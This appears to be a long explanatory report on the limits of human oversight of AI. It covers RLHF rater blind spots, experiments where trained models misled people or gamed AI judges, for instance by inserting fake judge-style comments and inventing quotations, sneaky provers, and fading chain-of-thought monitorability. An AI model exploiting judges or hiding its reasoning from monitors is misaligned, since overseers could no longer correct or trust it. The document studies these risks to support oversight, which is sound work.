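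The shop could also stop releasing changes until the tool is working again, so that no new errors go out in the meantime. This is the better choice when waiting does little harm, as with most new features, but a poor one for urgent repairs. A flight crew already in the air can't wait at all. Waiting also does more harm the longer an outage lasts, so an organisation that relies on it needs to know how long its outages tend to last. Bringing in outside experts works if they can arrive before the next important decision and their other clients don't need them at the same time.

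A second automated checker may be the cheapest protection, and it doesn't have to be very good. Suppose the organisation with the strong checker had kept the weak one as a backup. When the strong checker failed, the total would be 0.25 + 0.48 + 2.25 = 2.98, and reviewers would catch about 53% of errors instead of 21.5%. That is slightly more than the organisation with the medium checker catches with five times as much human skill.

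The backup has to keep working when the main checker fails, and many backups don't. Both tools may run on the same cloud service or be unable to read the same new programming language. They may also rely on the same incorrect reference material and so pass the same faulty change. A dependable backup also reduces the value of human skill, for the same reason that a better main checker does. An organisation that buys one would probably let its reviewers' skill decline further, leaving it worse off than before if both tools failed together.

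## How do the limits of human judges shape what AI models are trained to do?

A reviewer who misses an error lets one faulty change through. If people miss the same kind of error while rating a model's work for training, they can teach the model to make it more often.

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers train models on human ratings, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, often by picking the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because the main model will produce far more answers than people could read. The main model answers many questions, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The main model therefore learns from a prediction of what raters approve of, which may differ from what is correct.

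### How training can reward a hidden fault

Suppose a developer trains a coding model on problems like the online shop's double charges, and the model can try two kinds of fix. One recognises repeat charges by order number, which works 70% of the time and otherwise breaks something obvious. The other ignores any repeat charge within ten minutes, which always looks fine but always loses some genuine orders. Raters approve every working fix and reject every obviously broken one, but they spot the fault in the ten-minute fix only 20% of the time. They therefore approve the ten-minute fix 80% of the time and the order-number fix 70% of the time.

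Developers usually also penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, $p$ is the chance that the model chooses the ten-minute fix, and the reward model predicts approval perfectly, then full training changes the odds as follows:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}}=\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}\times e^{(0.8-0.7)/\beta}$$

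With $\beta = 0.02$, the odds rise 148-fold. The table shows what happens if the model initially chooses the ten-minute fix 10% of the time, and what would happen if raters spotted the fault 40% of the time instead.

| | Ten-minute fixes | Working fixes | Fixes that raters approve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters spot the fault 20% of the time: before training | 10% | 63% | 71% |
| After training | 94% | 4% | 79% |
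| Raters spot the fault 40% of the time: before training | 10% | 63% | 69% |
| After training | Under 0.1% | 70% | 70% |

When the model is trained with the weaker raters, approval goes up but the model ends up producing almost no working fixes. The raters' skill stayed the same, but they approved 22% of faulty fixes before the model was trained and 79% afterwards, because it had stopped making the mistakes they could see.

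In this example, training favours the hidden fault if raters miss it more often than the order-number fix works. Better raters or a better model can reverse this. If order-number fixes worked 95% of the time, training would favour them even with the weaker raters. Raters' limits should therefore matter most on tasks that the model can't yet do well.

### Random and systematic error

Raters also sometimes press the wrong button. If each did so 10% of the time, approval of the two fixes would move from 70% and 80% to 66% and 74%. The developer would need more ratings to detect the smaller gap, but the order would stay the same. But collecting more ratings doesn't correct an error that most raters make. If five raters each have an independent 20% chance of spotting the fault, a majority will spot it only 6% of the time.

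A small shared bias can grow in training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers biases that depend on raters' condition, which people working under the same conditions may share. If a share $f$ of ratings comes from affected raters, and their condition raises their chance of preferring one answer by $\delta$, the overall preference for that answer moves from $p_0$ to $p_0 + f\delta$. In one example it moves from 50% to 53%. Reward models commonly turn such a preference into a difference in score equal to its log-odds, here $\ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that gave the two answers equally often before training would give the favoured one 77% of the time afterwards. In practice a reward model has to fit many answers at once, so it would reproduce the bias only approximately.

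In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found errors that lean in one direction in two real sets of RLHF ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Judgements of harm have no answer key, so this doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right, but it shows how much the training signal can depend on who the raters are. Replacing people with a panel of AI judges doesn't necessarily help. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that adding judges barely improved accuracy because their errors were correlated, and that mixing models from different families didn't by itself make the errors independent.

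### The 2024 experiments and their correction

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another wrote programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general human preferences. For the programs, they imitated hurried raters by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

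They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the models' work before and after training. Readers had three minutes per answer and students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table shows the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
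| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly improved. On the stories, the trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that people found hard to read, so they relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. People spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they were not being lazy.

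These results are weaker evidence about ordinary training than they first appeared. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports that the study's code cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. The model often couldn't find the right answer, and its reward didn't depend on finding it, so it could score better only by being more persuasive.

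Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The full stories can't explain all of the change. When the researchers shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and step-by-step reasoning, the model learned little, but it still didn't gain reward while losing accuracy. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, whose problem descriptions had also been cut off in about a third of cases. So people did accept more wrong answers from the 2024 models, but a competent developer might not have produced those models. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and they say that training on user feedback has already led systems in public use to mislead people.

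Later experiments with AI judges found the same pattern without these faults. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF uses feedback from an AI instead of from people.) A smaller Gemini model judged whether each solution was correct without being shown the right answer. The trained model's accuracy on new problems reached 72.6% and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task better. The model had learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own, and 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. The experiment confirms that a model can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. But a person would surely notice this trick, so we can't infer which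 weaknesses a model would learn to exploit in people.

### Would better raters change the outcome?

AI judges also offer the closest evidence on whether better raters would help, because researchers can swap judges and rerun the training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics with judges of different quality. These are the results for the smaller model after 150 training steps.

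| Judge | Chance of scoring a right solution above a wrong one, before training | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 76% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 74% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

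Training tended to fool judges less if they were more accurate to begin with. Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, the correlation between a judge's initial accuracy and how far training fooled it was −0.69 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). But even the best judge accepted 47% of the smaller model's wrong solutions after training, up from 16% before. It also accepted a solution from the larger model in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

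None of the judges detectably improved the larger model either, although rewarding it for correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller model didn't clearly improve even when rewarded for correct answers, so its flat score under the best judge may be due more to the model than to the judge.

There is much less evidence on human raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a test where the same people rated comparable sets of answers under three conditions. When they saw only the conversation and two answers, their ratings slightly improved an existing reward model. Adding AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points, and a full procedure that included search engines and leading AI models raised it to 3.2. These results suggest that assistance improves raters' judgement, but they don't show whether expertise does. The test also measured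 only the reward model, not models trained with it. Raters who rely on AI tools might also pass on those tools' blind spots.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary their evaluators' ability. A direct test would be to train separate copies of the same model on ratings from novices, experts, and novices taught to find particular faults, then compare how often each copy made those faults. In the payment example, raising the rate at which raters spot the fault from 20% to 29% wouldn't change the direction of training, but raising it to 40% would. Small improvements in skill could therefore have no visible benefit until raters pass a threshold.

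Developers can also easily lose expertise when they combine ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's researchers in 2022 barely filtered their raters, hoping that a large and varied set of ratings would work about as well as a smaller, carefully checked one. This is sensible if errors are random, but it doesn't help if most raters share a blind spot. *REALM* (2026) notes that most developers who fine-tune models on human labels take a majority vote and discard the record of who gave which label. It proposes estimating each person's expertise instead, without checking their labels against trusted answers. This could reduce the weight of careless raters, but if nine out of ten people miss the same fault, the tenth may look unreliable.

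### Training models to be checkable

Developers can also train the model to produce work that its judges find easier to check, a quality researchers call legibility. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family without this goal, rewarding it only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem several times over, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had on the original model's solutions.

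The researchers' remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. They want the verifier to accept the prover's correct solutions (completeness) and to reject every wrong solution that a similar model could devise to fool it (soundness). Each round has two stages:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, including solutions from earlier rounds.
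2. They then train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it should write wrong ones that do.

If $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score on that problem, the prover's reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\-V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it doesn't}\\-1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

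In each round, the verifier is trained on tricks that worked in the previous one, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones. In an early round, the prover might multiply the wrong numbers. Its later mistakes are subtler and appear among otherwise correct steps.

By the end of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, and the prover had made about half the improvement it could have made if trained for correctness alone. The researchers call the lost half a "legibility tax". They were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check, and this may not hold outside school mathematics. Over the rounds of training, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, though the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws. An employer could plant such errors when testing reviewers.

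The prover-verifier game needs a verifier of suitable size. Training became unstable when the verifier was about 10,000 times smaller than the prover. When the two were the same size, the verifier didn't become harder to fool and the solutions were hard to read. Poor settings may have contributed to the failures at both sizes. The game also needs an answer key, so it can't yet replace ratings on tasks that lack one.

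*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. Developers would train a solver only for correctness, then train a "translator" to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. The checkable version might not reflect how the solver found its answer. This is acceptable if the goal is only to make the solution checkable, because a person can verify a proof without knowing how anyone discovered it.

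### Training with a critic

Debate can help a judge who has no answer key. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, people judged more accurately after reading debates, but nobody trained a model on their verdicts. An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), did train the debaters. Previous attempts to train debaters had not made judges significantly more accurate.

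Whether adding a critic improves feedback depends on the judge as well as the critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' programs and answers to logic puzzles, with or without a critic, but didn't use the verdicts for training. The critic helped in three of five pairings, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers add tests in mathematics and conclude that debate helps once the judge is capable enough.

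Where the critic helped, it cut the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. That matters more than reducing rejections of correct answers, because approving a wrong answer trains the model to repeat it, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. But a cut of that size would lower approval of the ten-minute fix from 80% to between 70% and 73%, which is still higher than approval of the order-number fix.

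Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model this way, to act both as a solver and as a critic that attacked the solver's work. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of votes in its favour, and the critic's was $1-r$, before penalties for breaking the format or length rules. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model that a program rewarded for correct answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between those two results, but this figure is uncertain because the gap is under five percentage points and the researchers ran the training with the program's rewards only once.

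More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, whereas it fell without one. This matters because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there. However, training with a critic took longer, and the judge remained exploitable. In early runs, the critic learned to write so much that the judge sided with it on almost every problem. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, though the solver also began to use capitals and make accusations.

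A critic told to be an "Honest Broker" learned the same behaviour as one told to attack. Kenton and colleagues expect players trained through debate to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe concurrent work in which the solver became more accurate even as the critic misled the judge with spurious objections. The judge may also limit how much a good critic can learn. When the researchers used the true answers for training, the critic learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

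### Rewards that a program can compute

For some tasks, developers can replace the human judge with a program that compares an answer with a key or runs tests on code. Using such a program produced the most accurate model in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, but a program checks only what someone wrote it to check. Wen and colleagues also used a program as the judge when they rewarded the programming model for passing only the two simplest tests. When they rewarded it for passing the full set, an average of 34 tests per problem, correctness improved and its faulty programs misled people far less often. The ten-minute fix would pass any set of tests that didn't include a deliberate second order.

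A correct final answer can also hide how the model got it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines science problems that models solve by shortcuts such as bisection, which finds a number by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. Every step can be right even though the model has done none of the analysis the problem was meant to test. This is fine for someone who only wants the number, but it misleads anyone who takes the score as evidence that the model can do the analysis. AI judges miss such shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve themselves. They also disagree about what counts as a shortcut. On the same 300 solutions, two judges flagged about 26% and a third flagged 46%.

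Elasky and colleagues observe that models rival the best people where programs can check the work but lag in areas such as creative writing and experimental design. This pattern is consistent with training working best where rewards are reliable. But some of the lag could have other causes, such as a shortage of good examples to learn from. Progress is also easier to notice where a program can measure it.

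### From one training run to a generation of models

In these experiments, researchers trained small or medium-sized models on a narrow set of tasks, mostly with AI judges. Commercial developers combine many kinds of reward and test models before release, so they may catch faults that the original raters missed. The claim that raters' blind spots have shaped whole generations of models is therefore an inference.

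The effect could build up over time. Kenton and colleagues consider it natural for developers to use one generation of models to judge the next. A model that had learned from human ratings to accept the ten-minute fix would then reward the next model for it, without anyone rating the fix again. Engineers who learned to review code alongside that model might later become raters. None of these experiments followed a fault from one generation to the next, so they don't show how often this happens.

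A trick that works on a judge in one task may easily work in others. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the benefit of the answer-checked reward carried over to new problems much less well, but the ability to win the judge's approval declined less. They suggest this is because a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skill depends more on the particular question.

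Hidden faults matter less when their consequences appear quickly. The shop's customers would complain within days about missing orders, and a developer could use those complaints to correct the training. A fault in a model's retirement savings advice might take thirty years to appear, and by then developers would have trained many more models on the same kind of approval.

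## When do builders fit the system to its overseers, and when do they remove them?

If builders find that people can't check a system well enough, they can retrain the system or change what people have to check. Four ways of doing the latter leave overseers with quite different jobs.

| Design choice | What people still have to do | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the system's reasoning readable | Read the reasoning, or act on alerts from a program that reads it | The model stops needing to write its reasoning down |
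| Have a machine check the result | Decide whether the machine checked the right statement | The statement leaves out something that matters |
| Redesign the work around the overseer | Judge the system's work, with better timing, training and rest | Employers skip the extra effort because it slows people down |
| Remove the overseer | Set limits beforehand and investigate failures afterwards | Nobody can step in when the designers have overlooked something |

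### Reasoning that people can read

AI models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to jotting down your working in mathematics. A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in for the next. These written steps also help overseers find faults. The agent that fixed the online shop's double charges might note that its ten-minute rule could miss genuine repeat orders and that no test covers them. An engineer who read that note would know about the fault before opening the code.

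In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from several competing AI companies called the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning a fragile opportunity, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, then interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which describes more than twenty ways in which oversight of AI could degrade. The institute's researchers consider written reasoning the most informative signal that overseers now have. Watching only a model's actions works when the harm is obvious, as when a model deletes a database, but the ten-minute fix looks like any other fix. Methods for examining a model's internal activity are promising, but the researchers don't think they are ready to replace written reasoning.

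We can't judge how likely any problem is from the number of possible problems. The estimates in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* are judgements, and the experts disagreed about important points, including whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will replace those that write out their reasoning. The report also says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. But developers don't routinely measure many of the properties these techniques depend on, so some of the loss could go unnoticed. The institute advises keeping reasoning and memory in text where possible, keeping the most fragile signals out of training, and reporting changes in them.

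Whether people can follow a chain of thought depends partly on who is reading. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways monitoring can fail: the text may lack the relevant information, or it may contain it in a form the monitor can't understand. A model can leave out that 2 × 2 = 4, because any reader can fill that in. By the same reasoning, an expert can follow a text with more gaps than a novice can, so the same chain of thought would become less useful if overseers lost expertise. Other AI systems increasingly do this reading, as Taylor notes in a summary of the institute's report, and people then see only what those systems flag.

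Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure directly on written reasoning, and that it will publish monitorability results for its new reasoning models. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. Companies have found this policy hard to follow. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of its Claude Mythos model's chains of thought to the system that assigned rewards, and the same error affected two other models. OpenAI had similar accidents and found no clear damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* replies that OpenAI's evidence rules out a huge effect, but not a serious one that is hard to measure.

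In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) reports that the company says it didn't intend this. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more computation before it has to write anything down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and could do little in a single step, so Hashim infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. But Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses the technique, and some safety researchers think that no company should take even a small step in this direction. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki has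 also warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. Under a European code of practice, developers report to the EU's AI Office on how well their models can be monitored.

Readable reasoning may fade even if no company decides to give it up. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better before they learn to reason can later solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also give models more control over what they write. These two abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the paper concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. Predicting text better is the main goal of the first stage of training, so this pressure remains even if a company promises not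 to grade the reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond this kind of monitoring.

Developers may be able to restore some readability through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because earlier training had compressed it. It is less clear whether this would work on a much stronger model that hardly needs to write out its reasoning. So far, companies seem most willing to protect readable reasoning where doing so reduces performance only slightly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends making monitorability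 a key metric in development and deployment decisions, which would matter most when the more readable model is also the weaker one.

### Results that a machine can check

If a program can verify the result, nobody has to read the reasoning. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program checks every step against fixed rules of logic, so it doesn't matter how long the proof is or who wrote it. AI systems now write Lean proofs of research mathematics, some far too long for a person to check by hand.

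People still have to judge whether the formal statement says what they meant. When Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean, people had first translated them by hand. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that if an AI does the translation, the theorem it proves may not match the original claim. Lean also has conventions that can surprise people. With natural numbers, for example, $3-5$ is 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. A theorem can also rest on assumptions that contradict each other, so that the proof is valid but applies to nothing.

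Ordinary software has the same problem. Suppose the online shop asks for a proof that its payment code never charges twice for an order:

$$\text{charges}(n)\le 1\quad\text{for every order } n$$

A shop that never charged anybody would satisfy this. A better statement is

$$\text{charges}(n)=1\quad\text{for every order } n \text{ that the shop sends}$$

This rules out the ten-minute fix, which would send out a customer's second order without charging for it. But it still allows the shop to charge the wrong amount, or to take the money and send nothing. The engineer no longer needs to follow the code line by line, but she has to know the business well enough to notice what the statement leaves out. She may also be less careful than usual, because a machine-checked proof looks conclusive.

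A person can sometimes check a claim without a full proof or seeing inside the model. Zhang and colleagues study claims that people can test in small random pieces. Suppose an AI says that multiplying two large tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, gives the table $C$. Redoing the multiplication would take a long time, so a person can instead use Freivalds' check, a standard method in computer science, which compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$ for a random list $r$ of zeros and ones. If $C$ is wrong, the two results differ for at least half of the possible lists, however the AI arrived at its answer.

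If people never made mistakes, five independent checks would therefore let a wrong table through at most one time in 32. Suppose instead that a person makes a mistake on 2% of checks, that a mistake can change the result either way, and that she rejects the table as soon as one check fails. The probability of passing $k$ checks is then at most $0.52^k$ for a wrong table and at least $0.98^k$ for a correct one.

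| Number of checks | Wrong table accepted, at most | Right table accepted, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |

More checks catch more wrong answers but also reject more right ones. A tired or inexperienced reviewer makes more mistakes, so this trade-off depends on her skill and working conditions, even though the method relies mostly on mathematics. The method also needs a claim that is definitely true or false and a test with a known chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second AI played the reviewer, so they don't yet know how reliably people would carry out the checks.

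### Redesigning the overseer's job

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose changing the work of oversight so that people can do it well. They argue that using AI agents wears down the attention and expertise needed to oversee them, and that most agents ask for approval at moments that fit the agent's workflow. Their position paper sorts remedies from earlier research into six groups.

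| Group | Examples | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate friction | Overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's, or say what evidence would change their mind | Experiments on decisions made with AI |
| Choice of decisions | People approve only consequential actions and review related changes together | Reports of "approval fatigue" among users |
| Monitoring the overseer | Managers plant known errors and watch for reviews that get shorter without good reason | Research on alert fatigue; some measures are new |
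| Training | Overseers regularly work without AI and study its typical errors | Research on automation and skill loss |
| Workload | Overseers take breaks, share shifts and rotate between tasks | Research on fatigue |
| Roles | Nobody reviews work whose approval benefits them, and reviewers have no output targets | Sterz and others' conditions for effective oversight |

Before seeing the agent's fix, the engineer at the online shop might have to write down how a fix should recognise a double charge. If she wrote "same order number" and the agent had used a ten-minute window, she would probably ask why.

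Some of the best evidence supports friction of this kind. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others in which making people think before they accepted an AI's answer reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users like such systems less. Friction may also not build lasting skill. Trattner's study of health claims found no clear lasting benefit from making people judge each claim before they saw the AI's answer.

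Monitoring overseers is useful mainly because people are bad at noticing their own decline. When an overseer misses a planted error, the employer could respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. But the employer could also use the same data in performance reviews, and overseers who know they are being timed can leave the page open for longer. Signs of fatigue also differ between jobs. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Ancker and others' study of clinical alerts, in which doctors accepted fewer reminders the more they received. A tired reviewer of an AI agent is more likely to accept too much than too little, since approving is usually quicker than objecting.

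Breaks, rotations, audits and planted errors still work when the overseer's judgement has slipped. But a prompt to reflect helps only if the person takes it seriously, which is least likely at the end of a long shift. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies and call for studies of how well these work with AI agents.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is still under way. The distinction is fair, but much of their evidence that people can't cope consists of self-reports and studies of other kinds of AI. People may well adapt to the parts of the job where they quickly find out about their mistakes, but the engineer who hears about a faulty payment months later has little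 timely feedback to learn from.

### Google takes the driver out

Google's self-driving project, now the company Waymo, started with a car that relied on a person to take over. Its monthly report for October 2015 describes the trial that changed its plans. In autumn 2012, the project lent cars to Google employees who had volunteered, and they could switch on the self-driving feature for the motorway part of their commute. The volunteers promised to watch the road the whole time and knew that a camera was recording them. Over the following weeks, many stopped paying proper attention. One was travelling at 65 miles per hour when he turned round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone.

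The project considered features that would keep drivers engaged but doubted they would work. It cited a government study in which some drivers took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels almost half a kilometre in that time. Even a driver who takes the wheel quickly may not know what is happening around the car. The project decided to build cars that need no help from anyone inside.

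This is Google's account of its own decision, and it leaves out how many volunteers there were and how often they looked away. Google also wanted to serve people who can't drive. The volunteers were licensed drivers who had been driving themselves to work until then, so a few weeks of automation had hardly reduced their ability to drive. They stopped watching because they got bored and trusted the car too much, and Google removed them for that inattention rather than for deskilling.

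People still have a role when a car has no driver. Waymo's cars can signal remote staff for advice in confusing situations, and engineers decide where the cars may drive. These people need to understand how the system fails, but they don't need a driver's reflexes.

Removing the overseer makes most sense when an error leaves her no time to think and the system can reach a safe state by itself, for instance by pulling over. The shop's engineer can wait until tomorrow to review a pull request, so the builder of a coding agent has much less reason to remove her.

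### What EU law asks of builders and employers

Builders in the European Union can't simply remove the overseers of some systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust automation too much. For systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Cars fall mainly under separate vehicle-safety law.

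Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must choose competent, trained overseers and give them authority and support. Authority matters because stopping a system is often only part of correcting it. As Gaube and colleagues note, a proper correction can mean changing the data or retraining the model, and a reviewer can't do either without help.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, both articles apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The dates that bind an organisation depend on how lawmakers dealt with that proposal.

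Neither article specifies how to test whether an overseer can still do the job. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, objects that a law can guarantee people the chance to intervene, but not that they can tell when to do so. It proposes that the rules require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system. They could do so in a test with planted errors, a requirement that would be much harder to meet with a training certificate.

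### Does weaker checking lead to designs that need less of it?

Several writers describe a loop in which people practise less and so check less well, builders respond with designs that need less checking, and people then practise even less. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes an early version of this loop for AI advice on policy and strategy. Errors in such advice are hard to see, so people trust it more than they should and have less reason to check it. Wider use then makes the advice look even more trustworthy.

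The evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

| Step | Best evidence | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People practise less once automation does the work | Only two of the 16 airline pilots in the simulator study still practised flying by hand from basic instruments at least sometimes | How much practice AI overseers get |
| Less practice weakens checking | Pilots struggled with navigation and hidden faults; unaided detection fell in Polish clinics but not clearly in Norwegian ones | Whether people get worse at overruling an AI |
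| Weaker checking leads builders to design for less checking | Google removed the supervising driver | Whether builders respond to lost skill as they did to lost attention |
| Such designs reduce practice further | Finnish accountants had to relearn work that software had done for over a decade | Whether regular practice would have prevented this |

The step from weaker checking to new designs has the least support. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that scrutiny falls as trust in AI grows over time, and that companies may loosen the rules on when an agent must ask permission so that it can work faster. This is plausible, but the review doesn't measure it. Companies might also loosen those rules because the agents have improved, regardless of how skilled their overseers are. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers link the decline of written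 reasoning to changes in the models, and nothing suggests that developers let it fade because readers had become worse at following it.

In a cycle that Mitchell and colleagues suggest, a tired overseer approves a plan because it reads smoothly. If developers treat that approval as a sign of success, they may train the agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer less careful. Developers do train models on human ratings, but Mitchell and colleagues present the full cycle as a possibility and don't report a case of it. Overseers would check this agent less even though it needed as much checking as before, whereas Google tried to build a car that needed less checking.

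Even a real loop need not end with nobody checking. Suppose practice falls by 10 points, which lowers checking skill by 5 points, and builders respond by cutting human checks enough to reduce practice by another 4. Each round is then 40% as large as the one before, and practice settles after a total fall of

$$10+4+1.6+\dots=\frac{10}{1-0.4}\approx 16.7\text{ points}$$

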